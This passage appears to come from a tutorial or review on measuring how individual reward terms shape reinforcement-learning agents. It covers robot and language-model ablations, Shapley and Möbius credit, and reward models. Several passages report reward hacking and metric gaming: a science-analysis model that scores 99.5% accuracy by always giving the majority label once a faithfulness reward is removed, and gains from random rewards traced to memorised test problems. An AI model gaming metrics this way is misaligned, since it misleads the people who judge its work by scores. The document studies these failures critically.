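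Torque variation was the only term whose removal left all three measures inside the interval. Gagné-Labelle and colleagues suggest it made so little difference because its coefficient is a million times smaller than the action rate's. The joint acceleration coefficient is only 2.5 times larger than torque variation's, but removing the joint acceleration term raised squared torque above the interval, without affecting completion or the course score. The researchers claim that both terms affect squared torque, but the table supports this only for joint acceleration.

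Only the large effects in this table are convincing. The interval for completion is about 13 points wide and comes from four runs, so a substantial effect could go undetected. There are also 33 comparisons, and if no term had any effect, about three would still fall outside a 90% interval by chance. The drop to 83.6% without the joint-error term could easily be due to chance.

A small coefficient doesn't always mean a small penalty, because it may multiply a large number. Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025), in *Gait in Eight*, trained a four-legged robot called HoneyBadger to walk forward at a target speed with this reward:

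max(tracking − 0.1 × yaw − 10 × tilt − 0.0003 × energy, 0)

The tracking term is 1 at the target speed. Yaw is the squared turning speed, tilt is the squared angle of the body from upright, and energy is the squared torque of the joints. The energy and tilt penalties can be similar in size, even though the coefficient for tilt is about 33,000 times the one for energy. If all twelve joints exert their nominal torque of 9 newton metres, the energy penalty is 0.0003 × 12 × 81, or about 0.29. The tilt penalty for leaning 10 degrees (0.17 radians) is about 0.30.

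Adding the three penalties to the tracking reward halved the number of falls during training, and the robot kept to the same target speed. Bohlinger and colleagues used ten seeds for each setting in simulation, but they report this reduction without an interval. They also report it for all the penalties together, so it doesn't show which one prevented the falls.

A designer who looked only at the trained robot's speed would miss the effect of the penalties. Falls during training matter because the method is meant for learning on a real robot, where a person has to step in after every fall and the hardware can break. Even without the penalties, the robot earns more reward by staying upright, because standing still earns a tracking reward of 0.5 per step and a fall ends the episode.

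The formula also keeps the total from falling below zero, so it isn't a plain sum. Once the penalties exceed the tracking reward, increasing them further doesn't change the total. Component values for the four terms would therefore not add up to the robot's overall Q-value.

### One term, several measures

Stairs are difficult for a legged robot partly because it must lift each foot high enough at the right time. *PGTT* (Ntagkas, Kiourt and Chatzilygeroudis, 2025) added two reward terms for this. The foot-phase term rewards the robot for moving each foot along a planned height path during its step, and the path is higher on rougher ground. The contact penalty subtracts 0.25 for each foot that touches the ground when it should be swinging.

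The other eleven terms reward the robot for matching its commanded speed and turning rate, or penalise:

- vertical movement, rolling and pitching, and tilting
- ending an episode early
- joint power and torque
- abrupt changes of action
- exceeding joint limits or straying from the default pose

Ntagkas and colleagues removed only their two new terms. They trained each version with five seeds and tested it on 1,000 simulated robots climbing stairs with 7 cm steps. The table gives medians across the seeds, with the 25th and 75th percentiles for success.

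| Reward | Success | Speed tracking | Turn tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 83.4% (83.1–83.8%) | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| Without foot phase | 75.5% (74.9–76.2%) | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| Without contact penalty | 82.6% (82.0–83.2%) | 0.995 | 0.996 |

The foot-phase term clearly improves success, by 7.9 points. The contact penalty's 0.8-point effect is less certain because the ranges overlap. With 1,000 robots tested per seed, each seed's success rate also has a standard error of about 1.2 points, not counting differences between training runs.

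The contact penalty may have little effect here because a foot that follows its planned path is already off the ground during the swing. The penalty might matter more in a reward without the foot-phase term, but Ntagkas and colleagues didn't test removing both terms.

Ntagkas and colleagues also count a trial as a success unless a prohibited behaviour, such as turning upside down, ends it early. A robot that stood still at the foot of the stairs could succeed by this measure, so readers need the tracking scores to tell whether it moved. The table's caption labels these scores as errors, but the paper treats higher values as better. Tracking was slightly worse with the full reward, which they attribute to the robot putting balance ahead of speed.

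In a separate test, Ntagkas and colleagues replaced their two terms with the gait rewards from two earlier methods and kept the network, observations and terrain the same. On a course of separate obstacles, the median success rate was 84.8% with their terms and 75.6% and 70.2% with the earlier methods' rewards. This test compares the terms only with specific alternatives, and the result depends on how well each alternative was tuned. They report similar tuning effort for all three methods.

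The choice of measure matters even more for the humanoid robot in *RuN* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). A network trained on human movement suggests a pose for each moment, and reinforcement learning trains a second network to correct it so that the robot stays balanced and follows commands. At each step, the robot can earn up to:

- 1.0 for matching the suggested joint positions
- 0.2 for matching the suggested joint velocities
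- 2.0 for moving at the commanded speed
- 0.5 for turning at the commanded rate

Twelve other terms cover balance, smoothness, effort and foot contact. They include 1 point per step for staying up and a penalty of 200 if the episode ends early. Li and colleagues removed the two imitation terms separately and the two command terms together. They don't report random seeds or uncertainty intervals. Lower values are better on every measure in the table. The first measure is a statistical distance between the robot's movements and a set of human movements.

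| Term removed | Distance from human motion | Joint position error | Speed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.875 | 3.83 | 0.287 |
| Joint position | 4.059 | 8.71 | 0.292 |
| Joint velocity | 1.027 | 4.57 | 0.296 |
| Speed and turning commands | 0.954 | 3.89 | 1.687 |

Removing the joint-position reward had the largest effect on how human the movement looked and the smallest effect on speed error. Removing the command rewards raised the speed error almost sixfold but left the movement nearly as natural as before. This is possible because the imitation rewards depend on the positions and velocities of the joints, not on where the robot's body goes.

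When Li and colleagues removed the command rewards, imitation got slightly worse on every measure in their table, although their text says it clearly improved. Without repeated runs, it is sensible to conclude that imitation hardly changed. The ablation therefore gives no evidence that the command rewards compete with natural movement.

### When a higher score means a worse model

Accuracy can be just as misleading for language models. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025), in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, trained small Llama models to analyse scientific arguments. The tasks included finding claims in grant abstracts, deciding whether a sentence is evidence for a claim, and writing replies to peer reviewers. The reward had four terms:

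- *Answer* scores the answer against a reference.
- *Faithfulness* uses a model of logical inference to score how well the reasoning and the answer fit together.
- *Attribution* is the proportion of the reasoning that the model can trace to the source text.
- *Format* rewards a correctly structured response.

A *gate* multiplies the weighted sum of these terms. It is close to 1 when the reasoning is long enough and overlaps with the source, and lower otherwise.

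Each term was removed in turn from the reward for a model with 1 billion parameters. The main results come from three training runs, but the ablation results are given without seeds or intervals. The table shows some of the 17 scores. F1 combines the proportion of a model's positive answers that are right with the proportion of true cases it finds, and ROUGE-L measures overlap with a reply written by a person.

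| Term removed | Claim detection, accuracy | Evidence detection, accuracy | Evidence detection, F1 | Evidence classification, accuracy | Replies to reviewers, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8 | 71.0 | 43.2 | 68.8 | 14.8 |
| Answer | 61.5 | 51.5 | 22.7 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| Attribution | 59.0 | 99.5 | 33.3 | 43.0 | 19.5 |
| Format | 75.5 | 94.5 | 32.4 | 58.5 | 19.7 |
| Faithfulness | 99.0 | 99.5 | 33.3 | 62.5 | 20.7 |

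Removing the answer reward lowered 16 of the 17 scores. The 7.5% score on evidence classification is far worse than guessing, since the task has only two labels, and probably means the model often gave neither. However, the collapsed run in *What Broke & Why* showed that the answer reward isn't always enough by itself.

Removing the faithfulness reward raised 13 of the 17 scores. Accuracy on claim detection rose from 84.75% to 99%, and accuracy on evidence detection from 71% to 99.5%. But about 98% of the evidence detection examples have the same label, "not enough information", so a model can be highly accurate without finding any evidence.

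The scores fit this explanation exactly. If 99.5% of the test examples have that label and the model gives it every time, its accuracy is 99.5%. Its F1 is 99.75 for that label and zero for the other two, so its average F1 is 33.25, the score in the paper. The model trained without the attribution reward has the same accuracy and average F1. The model trained on all four terms was less accurate but better at telling the labels apart.

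Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona suggest that removing the faithfulness reward lets models exploit weaknesses in the measures. That is consistent with the evidence detection results, but the gain on claim detection needs another explanation because F1 also rose, from 82.5 to 95.4. Part of this gain may be ordinary variation between training runs. In another of the paper's experiments, a model of the same size scored 95.5% on claim detection after reinforcement learning, and the paper doesn't mention removing a reward term. That model scored only 47% on evidence classification, compared with 68.75% for the full-reward model in the ablation. The two models may have trained for different lengths of time, but the gaps between their scores are as large as many of the ablation effects.

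The paper recommends keeping the faithfulness reward because earlier research suggests that it reduces logical errors. None of the 17 scores measures whether the model's reasoning supports its answer, so the ablation couldn't have detected that benefit.

The attribution ablation has a different limitation, which is that the gate still rewards overlap with the source after the attribution term is gone. Its overlap factor is 1 / (1 + exp(−8 × overlap)), which rises from 0.5 with no overlap to 0.98 when the overlap is one half, so a model can still nearly double its reward by drawing on the source. The ablation therefore shows the effect of removing only one of two incentives to use the source.

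### A confidence reward that may not improve confidence

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReFIne*, trained Qwen3 models to solve mathematics problems in labelled sections and rate their confidence in the answer from 0 to 10. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer, the right sequence of sections, references back to earlier sections, and accurate confidence. They removed the reference and confidence rewards in turn, but only for the smallest model (1.7 billion parameters), because each training run took about two days.

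Removing the reference reward lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks, including from 84.1% to 81.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Removing the confidence reward lowered GSM8K accuracy to 82.4% but raised accuracy on the AIME competition problems from 29.3% to 30.0%. The standard deviations on AIME are 4 to 6 points, so the AIME results don't show a difference. All the results come from ten evaluations on each benchmark, which don't measure how much accuracy would vary if Sun and colleagues trained the model again.

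The confidence results are more surprising. *Calibration error* measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, so lower is better:

| Reward | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.305 | 0.279 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Without references | 0.313 | 0.400 | 0.108 | 0.146 |
| Without confidence | 0.116 | 0.140 | 0.136 | 0.070 |

Without the confidence reward, the model was better calibrated on three of the four benchmarks. Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better on three of the four. Sun and colleagues nonetheless describe calibration as worse without the reward. Nearly every answer included a confidence score with or without the reward, probably because the model had learned to give one from the worked examples it trained on before reinforcement learning.

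Removing the confidence reward also changes how strongly the remaining reward favours correct answers. For a stated confidence p between 0 and 1, the confidence reward is 1 − (1 − p)² if the answer is right and 1 − p² if it is wrong. Leaving out the shared weight, a right answer earns this much more than a wrong one from the correctness and confidence rewards together:

1 + [1 − (1 − p)²] − [1 − p²] = 2p

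Without the confidence reward, a right answer earns 1 more than a wrong one. With it, the difference is 0.4 at 20% confidence and 1.8 at 90%. The confidence reward therefore weakens the incentive for correctness when confidence is low and strengthens it when confidence is high. This change in incentive might make the model less accurate or less well calibrated, so the ablation doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding accurate confidence.

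The readability results also conflict with the paper's description. Sun and colleagues had another language model compare each version's reasoning with that of a baseline called Plain. It chose the full-reward model over Plain in 72% of cases, the version without the reference reward in 70%, and the version without the confidence reward in 60%. The paper says that removing the reference reward did the most harm. Two rows of the table don't add up to 100%, but they would come very close if two entries in the last column were swapped.

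The model gets the reference reward for using the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan" in its reasoning. The ablation results don't include how often the model used these words without the reward, which would be the most direct test of the reward term.

Plain can't replace the missing ablations for the larger models, because it differs from the model trained on all four reward terms in two ways. It was rewarded only for correctness, and it was trained on worked examples in a different format. At 8 billion parameters, Plain solved 68.3% of the AIME 2025 problems, compared with 56.7% for the model trained on all four terms. The extra reward terms, the format or both could have caused the difference.

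### Gains from rewards that carry no information

If performance falls when a designer removes a reward term, the term evidently helped that training process, but the model may not have learned anything from the information in the term. Designers can test this with a *placebo reward*, which carries no useful information about the model's answers.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already trained on a lot of mathematics. Rewarding correct answers raised its score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 29.1 points. Rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding only incorrect answers by 24.1. Similar rewards often failed to improve models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

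Random rewards shouldn't teach a model anything on average, since each answer is as likely to be pushed up as down relative to its group. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to *clipping*, which limits how far GRPO can move the probability of a token in one round of updates. If the limit is 20% either way, positive advantages stop raising a token's probability once it has risen by more than 20%, but negative advantages can still lower it. Once the probability has fallen by more than 20%, only positive advantages have an effect.

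This favours tokens that the model already considers likely. A token with a probability of 90% can rise by at most 11%, to 100%, so it never reaches the upper limit and never gets the one-sided downward push, but it can still fall far enough to get the upward push. A token with a probability of 2% reaches the upper limit at 2.4%, a rise of 20%. Random rewards can therefore strengthen the model's existing tendencies.

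Qwen2.5-Math has a habit of writing code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of its answers containing code from 65% to over 90%. Strengthening an existing habit can raise a model's score if the habit helps it solve problems, but models without a useful habit of this kind don't benefit.

Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems before. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. When they trained models on newly generated arithmetic problems, which couldn't have appeared in earlier training data, only accurate rewards produced steady improvement.

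Both explanations may be right. Clipping explains how a random reward can change a model at all, and memorised problems help explain why the change raises its test score. The results on new problems suggest that accurate rewards matter more when the model can't rely on what it has memorised.

Training with the correct-answer reward raised the model's MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, while training with random rewards raised it by 21.4, so knowing which answers were correct added only 7.7 points. Comparing the trained model only with the untrained one would lead us to attribute the whole 29.1-point gain to the correct-answer reward.

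## Sharing credit when reward terms interact

The delivery robot's leave-one-out effects, in undamaged deliveries per trip, are 0.9 for the delivery term, 0.3 for the safety term, and 0 each for the time term and the uptime bonus. They add up to 1.2, but the robot makes only 0.9 undamaged deliveries per trip, so these effects can't be shares of its performance.

### Why single removals don't add up

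The extra 0.3 comes from counting one improvement twice. With the delivery term alone, the street and the path tie at 10 points, and the robot breaks the tie by taking the street, where it makes 0.6 undamaged deliveries. Taking the path adds 0.3, but the robot takes it only if its reward includes both delivery and safety. Removing either term loses that 0.3, so it is included in both terms' effects.

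Two terms that do the same job cause the opposite problem. Suppose the designer adds a damage penalty with the same values as the safety term, −6 on the street and −1 on the path. The robot still takes the path, and it would do so if either penalty were removed alone, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero. If the designer deleted both for that reason, the robot would go back to the street.

In both cases the terms *interact*: the effect of one depends on which others are present. A term with no effect of its own may be redundant, like the damage penalty, or idle, like the uptime bonus. Removing the suspected terms together distinguishes the two. In the prompt experiment by Yu and colleagues, accuracy was the same with correctness alone as with all four terms, so the other three look idle on these questions. Yu and colleagues suggest that the terms act jointly, but a large joint effect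 on accuracy should have appeared in that test.

*What Broke & Why* reports a collapse after every reward term except answer accuracy was removed, which shows that the other terms matter as a group. Not all of the experiments that removed one term at a time were complete, so it is unclear whether one particular term prevents the collapse or several could.

*FlowDPG* removed the progress term and the stage bonus, separately and together. The robot arm's coverage of the task's stages was 80% without the progress term, 76% without the stage bonus and 60% without either. Compared with the final bonus alone, the stage bonus therefore adds 20 points and the progress term adds 16. If these gains added up, the full reward would reach 96%. A lower figure would mean that the terms partly overlap. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so the terms could reinforce each other by at most 4 points. Terms often look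 redundant near the top of a scale because the second one has little left to improve.

### Averaging over every order

A designer could get shares that sum to the total improvement by starting with no reward terms, adding them one at a time, and crediting each with the improvement after retraining. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (2026) follows one such order for a currency-trading agent, using seven rewards that progressively enable more terms. Results worsened at the second reward, recovered over the next three, slipped at the sixth and were best at the seventh.

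The uneven progress that the paper interprets as a sign of interaction could also occur without one, because a penalty that always lowered performance by the same amount would cause a dip too. Detecting an interaction requires measuring the same term's effect alongside different sets of other terms, and testing the terms in a single order gives only one measurement of each effect.

The order also determines who gets the credit. If the robot's delivery term comes before safety, delivery gets 0.6 and safety 0.3. If safety comes first, it gets nothing and delivery gets 0.9. The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members, is the average over all possible orders. For n reward terms, it is

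φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [P(S with i) − P(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of terms that doesn't include term i. |S| is the number of terms in S, and P(S) is the average performance of agents retrained on those terms. The fraction before each difference is the proportion of orders in which exactly the terms in S come before i.

The robot has 16 possible sets of terms, but only three levels of performance:

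| Terms in the reward | Undamaged deliveries |
|---|---|
| Any set without delivery | 0 |
| Delivery without safety | 0.6 |
| Delivery and safety | 0.9 |

Time and the uptime bonus don't change these figures, so their Shapley values are zero. Delivery comes before safety in half of the orders and after it in the other half, so delivery's value is (0.6 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.75 and safety's is (0.3 + 0) / 2 = 0.15. The values add up to 0.9.

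The Shapley formula works for any inputs whose combinations have a score. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) applies it to the features of the state an agent observes. *Data-Driven Evaluation of Training Action Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) is closer to a retraining ablation. It treats the training algorithm as a black box and values each training action by how its presence changes the resulting performance. Other methods use Shapley values to divide a single reward among agents, as *Reinforcement Learning* describes, or among time steps, as in *SCAR* (2025). Dividing a reward this way shows where it was earned, but not which reward term produced the behaviour.

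### Separating joint effects from individual ones

Averaging conceals how much of a term's credit depends on other terms. *Möbius interaction terms* keep the individual and joint effects apart. For a set T of reward terms,

m(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) × P(S)

where the sum runs over every subset S of T, including T itself and the empty set. For two terms A and B, this is

m(A, B) = P(A, B) − P(A) − P(B) + P(no terms)

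The interaction between two reward terms is the part of the pair's performance that their separate effects don't explain. It is positive if the terms depend on each other and negative if they overlap.

In the robot example, the Möbius term for delivery alone is 0.6, and the one for delivery with safety is 0.9 − 0.6 − 0 + 0 = 0.3. All the others are zero. The Shapley value divides each Möbius term equally among its members, so delivery gets 0.6 + 0.3/2 = 0.75 and safety gets 0.3/2 = 0.15, as before. A leave-one-out effect counts each Möbius term in full for every member, so delivery gets 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 and safety gets 0.3, and the effects sum to 1.2.

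### A measured example from search agents

In *CO-GRAFT*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) studied language-model agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They measured all 16 combinations of an agent's four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing search queries, and giving the final answer.

In each combination, the model trained with reinforcement learning controlled some roles, and the same model before that training controlled the rest. The two models took turns writing a single response, with live searches. They answered the same 1,000 questions in every combination, taken from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the reference. P(S) was the score when the trained model controlled the roles in S.

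The table shows the results for reasoning, in percentage points. The last column sums all the Möbius terms that include reasoning. This sum equals the loss from using the untrained model for that role alone.

| Model | Total gain | Reasoning alone | Shapley value | Loss without trained reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 29.4 | 18.8 | 20.6 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B instruct | 19.5 | 11.0 | 7.0 | 5.8 |
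| Llama-3.2-3B base | 31.6 | 0.1 | 10.3 | 25.7 |

For the Qwen base model, all three ways of measuring reasoning's contribution produce similar results. For Llama, trained reasoning alone adds almost nothing, but the agent loses most of its gain without it. The Shapley value of 10.3 does not show this difference. The largest pairwise term, 8.8 points, is between reasoning and decision, and trained decisions alone made Llama 2.5 points worse.

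The four roles in the Qwen instruct model are partly redundant. Their separate gains add up to 34.6 points, far more than the total gain of 19.5, and all six pairwise interaction terms are negative. Apparently, either better reasoning or better answers could fix many of the same questions.

The smaller interaction terms are less certain. Chandradevan and colleagues report about one point of random variation in each score. If these errors are independent, a pairwise term, which combines four scores, varies by about 2 points, and a four-role term, which combines 16, varies by about 4. Llama's 8.8-point term is well above the random variation, but its four-role term of 2.8 is within it.

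The choice of measure also affects the shares. On a larger Qwen model, the answer role received 38% of the gain when answers had to match exactly, but −5% under more lenient scoring. Training had mostly taught that model to format its answers correctly.

CO-GRAFT divides gains by role, not by reward term. It swaps control between two finished models and never trains an agent on a different reward, so it can't show which term improved Llama's reasoning or decisions. Its arithmetic also works for reward terms, provided that P(S) comes from retraining. Its warning applies to them too: a term's effect measured alone, its effect measured by removal and its Shapley value can differ widely.

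### When an equal split is only a convention

Adding or removing the safety term changes the robot's performance by either 0 or 0.3 undamaged deliveries, depending on whether the delivery term is present. The Shapley value, which is a rule for sharing credit, averages these two causal effects and assigns safety 0.15, but no change to the robot's reward produces a difference of that size.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, examine the properties behind that rule. Besides adding up to the total, Shapley values satisfy three axioms:

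- *Symmetry*: two terms that always have the same effect get equal credit.
- *Dummy*: a term that never has an effect gets none.
- *Additivity*: if a performance measure is the sum of two others, a term's credit for it is the sum of its credits for those two.

The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies all of these conditions. Without additivity, other divisions would also qualify, such as splitting the total equally among all terms that have any effect, which gives delivery and safety 0.45 each.

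Additivity permits splitting the robot's performance into one part worth 0.6, which needs only the delivery term, and another worth 0.3, which needs both terms. Neither term produces any of the second part alone, so symmetry requires splitting the credit for it equally. The retraining results show that both terms are necessary for the 0.3, but they give no reason to assign half of it to each. Additivity seems less questionable when a designer adds two separate scores together, such as deliveries and energy savings.

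Shapley values also depend on what the designer counts as a separate term. Adding the duplicate damage penalty to the reward raises delivery's value from 0.75 to 0.8 and gives each penalty 0.05. Together the two penalties get 0.1, less than the 0.15 that safety had before, although the robot behaves the same. Kumar and colleagues prove the general version of this result for duplicated inputs to a prediction model. In a reward, splitting one penalty into two can therefore lower its apparent importance.

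Another weakness of Shapley values is that they depend on agents nobody would deploy. Suppose the robot's tie rule favoured the path over the street. Delivery alone would then give 0.9, while delivery with time but without safety would still give 0.6. The Shapley values would become 0.85 for delivery, 0.1 for safety and −0.05 for time, but neither the robot trained on the full reward nor any of the four leave-one-out effects would change.

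One response is to average only over orders that make sense. Kumar and colleagues describe a proposal by Frye and colleagues to use only orders that put known causes before their effects. A designer could similarly require delivery to come before safety, because a robot rewarded only for avoiding collisions has no reason to move. Delivery would then get 0.6 and safety 0.3. This division is easier to interpret, but it relies on the designer's judgement about the order.

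Another response is to credit interacting terms as a group. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example of a function X₁ + 2X₂X₃, where each input averages 0 and equals 1 in the case being explained. All three inputs get a Shapley value of 1, although changing X₂ or X₃ has twice the effect of changing X₁. Its method would instead give X₂ and X₃ a joint credit of 2.

Giving interactions their own scores still leaves some choices to convention. *Faith-Shap* (2022) notes that the usual axioms no longer determine a unique answer once groups receive scores as well as individuals. Möbius terms have an exact definition, but they measure interactions starting from an empty reward. For example, delivery and safety have a Möbius term of 0.3 even with the duplicate penalty available, but adding safety to delivery changes nothing if that penalty is already in the reward.

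An equal split does little harm when joint effects are small, as with reasoning in the Qwen base model. It can also help a designer decide which terms to examine first. But when a joint effect is large enough to change the decision, the designer should report performance with both terms, with each one alone and with neither. The robot's performance is 0.9 with both terms, 0.6 with delivery alone, and 0 with safety alone or with neither. These figures show that safety is useful only alongside delivery, which a reader couldn't tell from the Shapley values of 0.75 for delivery and 0.15 for safety.

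### The cost of measuring every combination

Computing exact Shapley values for n reward terms requires retraining the agent on all 2ⁿ subsets of those terms, which means 16 subsets for four terms and over a million for twenty. Each subset also needs several runs.

When a reward has few terms, this can take fewer runs than removing terms one at a time. The earlier leave-one-out design used 450 runs to detect 2-point effects. Each Shapley value uses the results from all 16 sets, so more of the noise averages out. If every set is equally noisy, 15 runs per set, or 240 in total, give Shapley values the same standard error as those leave-one-out effects. But Shapley values can be smaller, which makes them harder to detect. Safety's Shapley value is half its leave-one-out effect, so detecting it takes four times as many runs as it would if the two were equal.

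Measuring the interaction between two terms requires only four rewards, but it takes more data than measuring a single effect because the estimate combines four noisy averages instead of two. With a standard deviation of 4 points, detecting a 2-point interaction with 80% power takes about 126 runs per reward, or about 500 in total. Detecting a leave-one-out effect of the same size takes about 126 runs in total.

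A *factorial design* is an experiment that tests terms in combination. Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) ran something close to one in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*. They trained simulated human arms to point at targets, track them and press the right button. The reward had three terms: a bonus for completing the task, a penalty for distance from the target and a penalty for effort.

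Three terms have only eight on-off combinations, but Selder and colleagues also varied the weights and formulas, and released 517 trained policies. They estimate that advanced models of the body take 12 to 72 hours to train per design, so 517 such runs would take one workstation between eight months and four years. They found that the distance term was essential for guiding movement, while the bonus ensured that the arm finished the task. They illustrate one failure in which the arm moves towards a button without pressing it. The effort term was optional, and they advise adding it only if the movement is unstable, for instance if the arm trembles.

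A *fractional factorial design* tests a balanced selection of the combinations. For the robot, the eight sets with an even number of terms would be enough. Delivery appears in four of them, with an average performance of 0.75, and the other four score 0, so its effect is 0.75. The same comparison gives 0.15 for safety and 0 for time and uptime. These effects equal the Shapley values because the robot has no interactions among three or more terms. But the selection can't show which pair is interacting, because an interaction between delivery and safety would look the same as one between time and uptime.

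With more terms, the designer can sample orders at random. For twenty terms, each order needs 19 rewards between the empty set and the full one, so 50 orders take about 950 runs at one run per reward. The average improvement from adding a term estimates its Shapley value, and the variation between orders shows how uncertain the estimate is.

*SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different sampling method, KernelSHAP, to divide credit among the utterances in a conversation. It samples up to 200 subsets of utterances, simulates two continuations from each, and fits a regression in which every utterance adds a fixed amount to the score. Very small and very large subsets get the most weight because they show what an utterance does alone and what the group loses without it. With four utterances, a subset of one or three has twice the weight of a subset of two. The method could work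 for reward terms, but it would need far more compute because a full training run would replace each simulated conversation.

### Credit based on training curves

*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit without testing subsets of reward terms. A language model writes reusable reward modules, which the system combines in a weighted sum. Each module's credit depends on the weight the language model proposes for it and on the correlation during training between the module's reward and the agent's performance, allowing for a delay between the two. The system also correlates changes in reward with changes in performance, smooths the credit over successive rounds, and favours modules it has rarely tried.

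These correlations require no extra training runs, but they can give a useful term little credit. Suppose the delivery robot first stays put, then takes the street, and finally takes the path. Its performance rises from 0 to 0.6 to 0.9, while its safety reward goes from 0 to −6 to −1. With no delay between the two series, the correlation is −0.34, although removing the safety term would reduce undamaged deliveries by a third. Penalties often have this problem because an agent that does nothing avoids them. A positive correlation is ambiguous too, because a module's reward may rise as a result of better performance rather than cause it.

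Liu and colleagues tested the weighting scheme by letting the language model choose modules and weights without the correlations. Across three tasks, the resulting rewards averaged 64% of the full system's score. Most of the drop came from a block-stacking task, where the score fell from 0.313 to 0.044, but the full system's scores there had a standard deviation of 0.244 across five seeds. The experiment gives some evidence that the credit helps the search for a good reward. It doesn't test whether removing a module with more credit would hurt performance more.

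### Aligned, orthogonal and conflicting terms

Comparing the reward terms directly is another way to look for interactions without retraining. According to *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) classify pairs of terms as *aligned* if they favour the same behaviour, *orthogonal* if they are largely unrelated, and *in conflict* if they work against each other.

Nadaf's software applies the division to reward models, the networks that score a language model's responses. It represents each term as a direction in the network's internal activity and calculates the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and −1 if opposite. Pairs above 0.5 count as aligned, those between −0.2 and 0.2 as orthogonal, and those below −0.3 as in conflict, while the remaining values have no label.

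Nadaf tested two reward models on helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. The cosines between these qualities ranged from 0.534 to 0.917 in one model and from 0.341 to 0.954 in the other. No pair was orthogonal or conflicting, so the test doesn't show whether the software can detect a conflict. It also involved no retraining, so it couldn't show whether aligned terms are redundant in practice.

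The robot example shows why the labels can't replace retraining. A simple equivalent of the cosine here is the correlation between two terms' values across the robot's three options, which are taking the street, taking the path and staying put. For delivery and safety, the correlation is −0.63, well within the range labelled as conflict, because moving earns the delivery reward but risks collisions. Yet the robot performs best with both terms, and their interaction is positive. Time and safety have a correlation of 0.04 and would be labelled orthogonal, although they favour different routes when the robot chooses between the street and the path.

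## Finding what a learned reward model rewards

The methods so far start from a reward that a designer wrote as a sum of known terms. Many language models train instead on a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one score. Nobody wrote a list of terms for it. To find out what it rewards, researchers either build named scores into the network or pick a quality, such as length or politeness, and measure how the score changes with that quality.

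### One score and no list of terms

Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another AI has chosen the better one. The standard Bradley–Terry method turns a difference in scores into the probability that response y⁺ beats response y⁻ for prompt x:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)]))

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices more probable. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to every response's score doesn't change these probabilities.

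Suppose people compare the delivery robot's three options and choose according to this formula, with the original totals of 22 for the street, 24 for the path and 20 for staying put. They pick the path over the street 88% of the time and the path over staying put 98% of the time. A reward model can reproduce these choices exactly with scores of 2, 4 and 0. These scores leave out the uptime bonus, which no comparison of these options could recover.

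The other terms are also hard to recover. The path's 2-point lead could come from 5 points for safety minus 3 for time, or from 2 points for safety with no time penalty. Telling these possibilities apart requires options that differ in only one respect, such as two equally slow routes with different collision risks. Most tests of reward models try to create such pairs by editing responses.

### Building named scores into the model

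ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters that Wang and colleagues released in 2024, has something closer to a list of terms. It predicts 19 separate scores, called objectives, and a *gate* sets the weight of each one after reading the prompt. In simplified form, the total is

r(x, y) = g₁(x)r₁(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x)r₁₉(x, y)

The weights depend on the prompt but not on the response, so the difference in total score between two responses to the same prompt splits exactly into 19 parts, much as it does in a reward difference explanation.

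The gate's weights change from prompt to prompt. Suppose one response scores 0.2 higher than another on correctness and 0.3 lower on brevity. If the gate gives correctness a weight of 0.7 and brevity 0.3, the first response wins by 0.05. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, it loses by 0.10. No single set of weights describes the model, although Nadaf's software averages the 19 objectives by default to get one overall direction.

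An objective's name describes the labels it learned to predict, not the features of a response that raise its score. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) points out that splitting a reward into aspects doesn't explain why the model gave each aspect its score. If the responses that annotators rated as helpful were also longer, a helpfulness score could partly measure length.

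Named scores can also overlap. Nadaf found no orthogonal or conflicting qualities in two models, one of which was ArmoRM. Setting one objective's weight to zero may therefore have little effect, because the remaining objectives can reward much the same responses.

### Rewriting a response twice

To test whether a reward model rewards an attribute, such as length, the designer needs the *average treatment effect*, the average change in score when a response gains the attribute and everything else about it stays the same. Comparing the average scores of long and short responses doesn't isolate the effect of length, because long responses may also be more accurate or better formatted.

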